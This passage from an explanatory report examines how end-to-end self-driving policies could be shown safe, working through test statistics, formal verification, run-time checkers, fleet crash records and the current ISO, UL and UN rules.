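Mobileye also uses a mixed system. Its *Compound AI*, from July 2025, describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting that combine end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), the company assigned planning errors to RSS at the CES trade show that year. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a slower layer for understanding context, separate from the fast decisions that safety depends on. General Motors also uses the term "compound AI", and Agarwal, in *Compound AI*, argues for keeping end-to-end learning while "reintroducing structure where it matters most".

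Wayve's system is closer to a single network. Claims Journal reports that it translates sensor data into driving decisions, and that it also produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. If the map restricts the car's path, engineers can adjust that restriction, much as they can adjust UniAD's collision term. If the map is only a side output, they can read it but can't use it to control the car's path. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, which plans to use the system in a van in Japan, calls it the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into".

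Tesla moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago, according to Claims Journal. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) describes Tesla's system as camera-only and learning from customers' cars. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz), a slide presentation from Tesla's competitor Mobileye, also labels Tesla "end-to-end" and classifies Waymo and Mobileye as compound systems. The "end-to-end" label doesn't reveal whether other software limits the path that Tesla's network proposes. Tesla's owner's manual lists what drivers can set but doesn't explain how those settings reach the network.

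NVIDIA's published models don't show what its customers' cars run either. The company presents the Alpamayo family as teacher models for smaller networks in the car, and a smaller network may respond differently to the same request. To find out whether a passenger can direct such a car, testers would have to run the swap tests on the installed network together with any checker that comes after it.

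## What a safety argument for an end-to-end policy needs

Swap tests can measure how a car responds to requests. A regulator also needs an argument that connects such tests to whether the car is safe enough for public roads. This argument is usually a safety case, which Koopman (2025) defines in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

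A manufacturer may claim that its car stops at red lights and offer 10,000 recorded stops as evidence. In its safety argument, the manufacturer has to explain why those stops are a good guide to how the car will behave at the next red lights it encounters.

People also disagree about what a safety argument should conclude. Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman objects that this only means "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to calling food non-toxic when the question is whether it's edible.

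### An argument in four premises

A safety case for an end-to-end policy that takes commands could rest on four premises. The "permitted conditions" are the roads, weather and speeds for which the manufacturer allows the car to drive itself.

1. The policy responds correctly to commands throughout its permitted conditions.
2. The tests of the policy represent those conditions.
3. A run-time checker contains the hazardous errors that remain.
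4. Every software update preserves all of this.

Therefore, the car is acceptably safe in its permitted conditions.

Nobody can test this argument until it includes a maximum rate of hazardous errors. The calculations below use one per million commands, only as an example.

### Whether the policy responds correctly

For requests in ordinary language, the evidence is against the first premise. In Language2Drive's CARLA tests, no system completed more than about 1% of the pairs of opposite requests.

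A manufacturer could reply that its car accepts only a few fixed commands and that ignoring most of them is harmless. A car that misses a turn and takes the next one delays its passenger by a few minutes. Safety would then require only that no command leads to a dangerous path.

This reply works for "turn left" but not for "pull over", which a passenger may say because someone is ill or the car is on fire. A safety case therefore has to list the commands that safety depends on and support each with paired tests. Text from the policy saying that it is pulling over would be poor evidence that it follows the command, since the path may not depend on the text.

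### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded 321 encounters with intersections. Even if a policy made the requested turn in all 321, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.9%, or nearly one turn in a hundred.

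Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A policy has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 2 million trials meets the limit, but has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials.

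If a car receives ten turn commands an hour, three million commands take 300,000 hours of driving, which is too much for a research group but not for a large fleet.

### Why similar scenes count for less

The formula requires independent trials, but the 321 encounters took place at only 117 intersections, an average of about 2.7 per intersection. A policy that misses a side street because a hedge hides it will probably miss the same street on the next visit.

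Statisticians make a rough correction for this with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of trials per intersection and ρ is the correlation between results at the same intersection. With ρ = 0, all 321 trials count. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 172 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.7%. If every visit to an intersection gives the same result (ρ = 1), only the 117 intersections count, and the bound is 2.6%.

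Testing each encounter at three distances from the stop line would produce 963 plans but little extra evidence, because the three images show the same street seconds apart. Similarly, a million runs through 100 simulated junctions may reveal a lot about those junctions, but they still sample only 100 junctions.

### Conditions missing from the tests

Even independent trials support a failure rate only for conditions like those in the test. If condition *k* makes up a share q_k of real driving and the policy fails there at a rate p_k, its overall failure rate is

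p = Σₖ q_k p_k.

If the permitted conditions include snow, which affects 0.1% of commands, but all 3 million clean trials took place on dry roads, the trials give no information about how the policy performs in snow. It might fail there every time, so the overall upper bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit.

Testers can add snow once they think of it, but Koopman raises a harder objection in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues that there are huge numbers of rare situations, each too unlikely to appear in the training data but together too common to ignore. If 100,000 kinds of rare event each affect one command in 10 million, together they affect 1% of commands. A million recorded commands would include only about a tenth of these kinds, and the missing ones would still affect 0.9% of commands.

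Some of these situations involve only familiar objects. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. The training data may include plenty of people, poles and stop signs but not this combination.

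Waymo uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so engineers can test events such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes before a car encounters one on the road. It also uses an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo writes that without the Critic, the driving software risks being the only judge of its own driving.

Simulation helps find failures, but it can't establish how often each situation occurs on real roads. Without those frequencies, nobody can turn simulated results into an overall failure rate. Koopman accepts that no one will catch every rare case and asks whether companies can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

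A manufacturer can also narrow the permitted conditions, for example by excluding snow. That makes the tests more representative, but the car then has to recognize snow and safely stop driving.

### What formal verification can prove

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no number of trials can do. Formal verification of a neural network means proving a statement of the form

for every input x in a set X, the output F(x) is in a set Y.

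One method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Take a tiny network that receives two brightness values, *u* and *v*, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Its hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(0.5 + u − v) and h₂ = ReLU(v − u),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It steers 10h₁ + 5h₂ degrees to the left. Since u − v lies between −0.2 and 0.2, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The steering angle is therefore between 3 and 8 degrees, which proves that this network steers left for every permitted input.

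The true range is 4 to 7 degrees. The method gives a wider one because it treats the two units as independent, although h₂ is positive only when h₁ is low. It therefore could not prove the true claim "at least 3.5 degrees". Exact methods avoid this by treating each ReLU unit's on and off states as separate cases, but 20 undecided units can already produce about a million cases, and Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters.

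Researchers have verified small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs are a few quantities such as distance, speed and heading, so "an intruder is close and straight ahead" is easy to write as a set of numbers.

The requirement "turns left when told to" is much harder to state precisely for a network that uses cameras. A proof would have to show that for every image in which a left turn is possible and safe, the command "left" produces a path that turns left. Even the 200-by-88-pixel color images that Codevilla and colleagues used contain 52,800 numbers each, and no formula identifies the images in which a left turn is possible. A program that could identify them would already solve much of the perception problem. Engineers could train a second network to identify these images, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

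They could state a narrower property. Let x₀ be a recorded image and θ the final heading of the planned path, with left positive. The property is

θ(F(x, left)) − θ(F(x, right)) ≥ 60° for every image x within ε of x₀,

where "within ε" means that no pixel differs from the recording by more than a small amount. A proof would establish that the command changes the path at this intersection despite slight noise in the image. It would not cover a pedestrian stepping into view, who changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, or the next intersection.

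Proofs are more practical for a checker that works with positions and speeds, such as one that applies the RSS rules, but they hold only if the checker's measurements are correct.

### Whether a checker contains the remaining errors

A checker seems to reduce the testing needed. If the policy makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 commands and the checker misses one error in 1,000, only one command in a million leads to a hazard. About 3,000 trials seem enough to establish each rate.

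However, the second rate applies to errors the policy has made. Testers need 3,000 of these errors, all caught, and a policy that errs once in 1,000 commands takes about 3 million commands to produce that many. Testing the whole system directly would take about as many commands.

Engineers can test the checker by giving it unsafe paths on purpose. But these artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones, which may come from poor sensor data that also misleads the checker.

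Waymo calls its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale, because it's hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions. The company describes what the layer checks but gives no miss rate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts this approach with the more purely end-to-end systems of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

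People can also limit the harm from a policy's errors. Koopman argues that robotaxis currently depend on remote assistants, who help when the car has low confidence, for example about the color of a traffic light. The car has to detect that it needs help, but machine learning models tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for. The assistant needs an accurate picture of the scene, enough time, and enough control over the car. An assistant who mistakes a red light for green may send the car through it, because the car has no better information.

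In supervised systems, the driver is responsible for catching the policy's errors. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call supervised end-to-end driving a key emerging product category that several manufacturers plan to deploy from 2026 onwards. A safety case for such a car needs evidence that drivers notice errors in time, so it doesn't carry over to a driverless version.

### Whether an update preserves the evidence

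Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Retraining changes many behaviors at once, and fixes to one maneuver have made others worse.

A developer could respond by rerunning the same tests on each new version, which is useful for finding regressions. But if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes, the test scenes gradually become training data, and the 3/n bound no longer holds. Each safety case would need some scenes that the engineers have never used.

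Koopman also warns that retraining may fail to remove a fault. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behavior easier to get but bad behavior harder to correct, because engineers have to work out which data will change it. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The case is imperfect evidence for his explanation, since Waymo says its system isn't purely end-to-end.

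Engineers quoted in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* make a similar point about finding faults. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden, a research center, says finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible" in an end-to-end system. Koopman wants a layer in the middle of the network where people can "wiretap" the process.

Mathias Pillin, technology chief of the supplier Bosch Mobility, says the company keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together so that the interfaces between them adapt. Engineers can inspect those interfaces, but they may not be able to interpret what they find. When an audience member asked Pillin how readable the interfaces are, he had no clear answer.

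### The argument from miles driven

A company with a large fleet can skip the four premises and count crashes. Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse.

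The last figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Although three is a small count, the difference is too large to be luck. If the crashes are independent and the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

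Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. Koopman compares the risk of dying in a car crash, per mile, to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets, which is roughly one death per 97 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 292 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, so its record would fall short even if none of its crashes was fatal. The gap was much larger when Waymo was giving just over 50,000 paid rides a week. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated then that the company would need perhaps 20 years to close it.

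The record is strong evidence about the whole service in the places where it operates. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The service also includes the validation layer and remote assistants, so the record can't show how safe the policy would be without them. The record also doesn't compare what the cars do under different commands.

Another company also can't use Waymo's safety record as evidence for a different kind of system. Koopman told Yoshida that even a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data carried over would be "really suspect". Yoshida also asked Waymo whether it had begun using EMMA, its researchers' end-to-end model, in its cars. A spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety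 at scale and that the company combines end-to-end learning with other methods.

Ordinary updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June, or about 17 million a month. At a rate of three serious crashes in 271 million miles, it would average about 0.2 a month. If an update made the cars five times as dangerous, the average would rise to about 0.9, but there would still be a 39% chance of a month with no serious crashes.

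Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a change sooner. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarizes a European Commission analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures would miss a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is nearby.

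### What the industry standards ask for

Four industry documents cover different parts of the argument. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Document | Published | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011, revised 2018 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation |
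| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | 2020, later revised | The contents of a safety case for an autonomous product |

A policy that ignores the command "pull over" has no broken part, so the failure belongs under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving truck developer Torc, ISO 21448 calls for companies to identify possible weaknesses in the specification of machine learning and in its data, and to analyze the training process. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, calls for arguments that testing follows best practice for machine learning and evidence that tools are used with suitable rigor. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.

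None of these requirements specifies a test that changes only the command. A company could still include one, because it has to deal with command failures that cause hazards. But these are safety standards, and a car that safely drives straight on after the command "left" has caused no hazard.

### The UN rules and their status

The United Nations has drawn up two regulations with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a partly different group, which includes the United States, Canada and China.

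The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or designated assessor reviews the case. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning documented processes for managing risk throughout the vehicle's life. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe rules that rely more on these processes and on monitoring cars in service than on pass/fail tests.

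Countries voted for both sets on June 24, 2026, but Regulation 185 is not in force as of December. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. The formal notice of July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The global technical regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each country decides whether to put all or part of it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA, the US regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. The UN rules exclude assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they don't apply to a supervised end-to-end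 policy.

Even for driverless cars, the rules don't appear to require evidence that the car follows navigation commands. They regulate the driving task, which, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, excludes choosing the destination and planning the route. A car that safely takes the wrong exit may therefore have performed the driving task.

The closest thing to a rule about obeying commands concerns switching the system off. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clarifying that the system must respond when a user asks to deactivate it.

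Requirements specific to end-to-end systems may follow. In the same month, Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the issues such systems raise, discuss possible requirements, and then draft amendments. The group's timetable calls for final proposals by January 2029. Japan's stated concerns are that end-to-end decisions are hard to see into, hard to reproduce and hard to trace after an accident, and they do not include whether the car does what its passenger asks.
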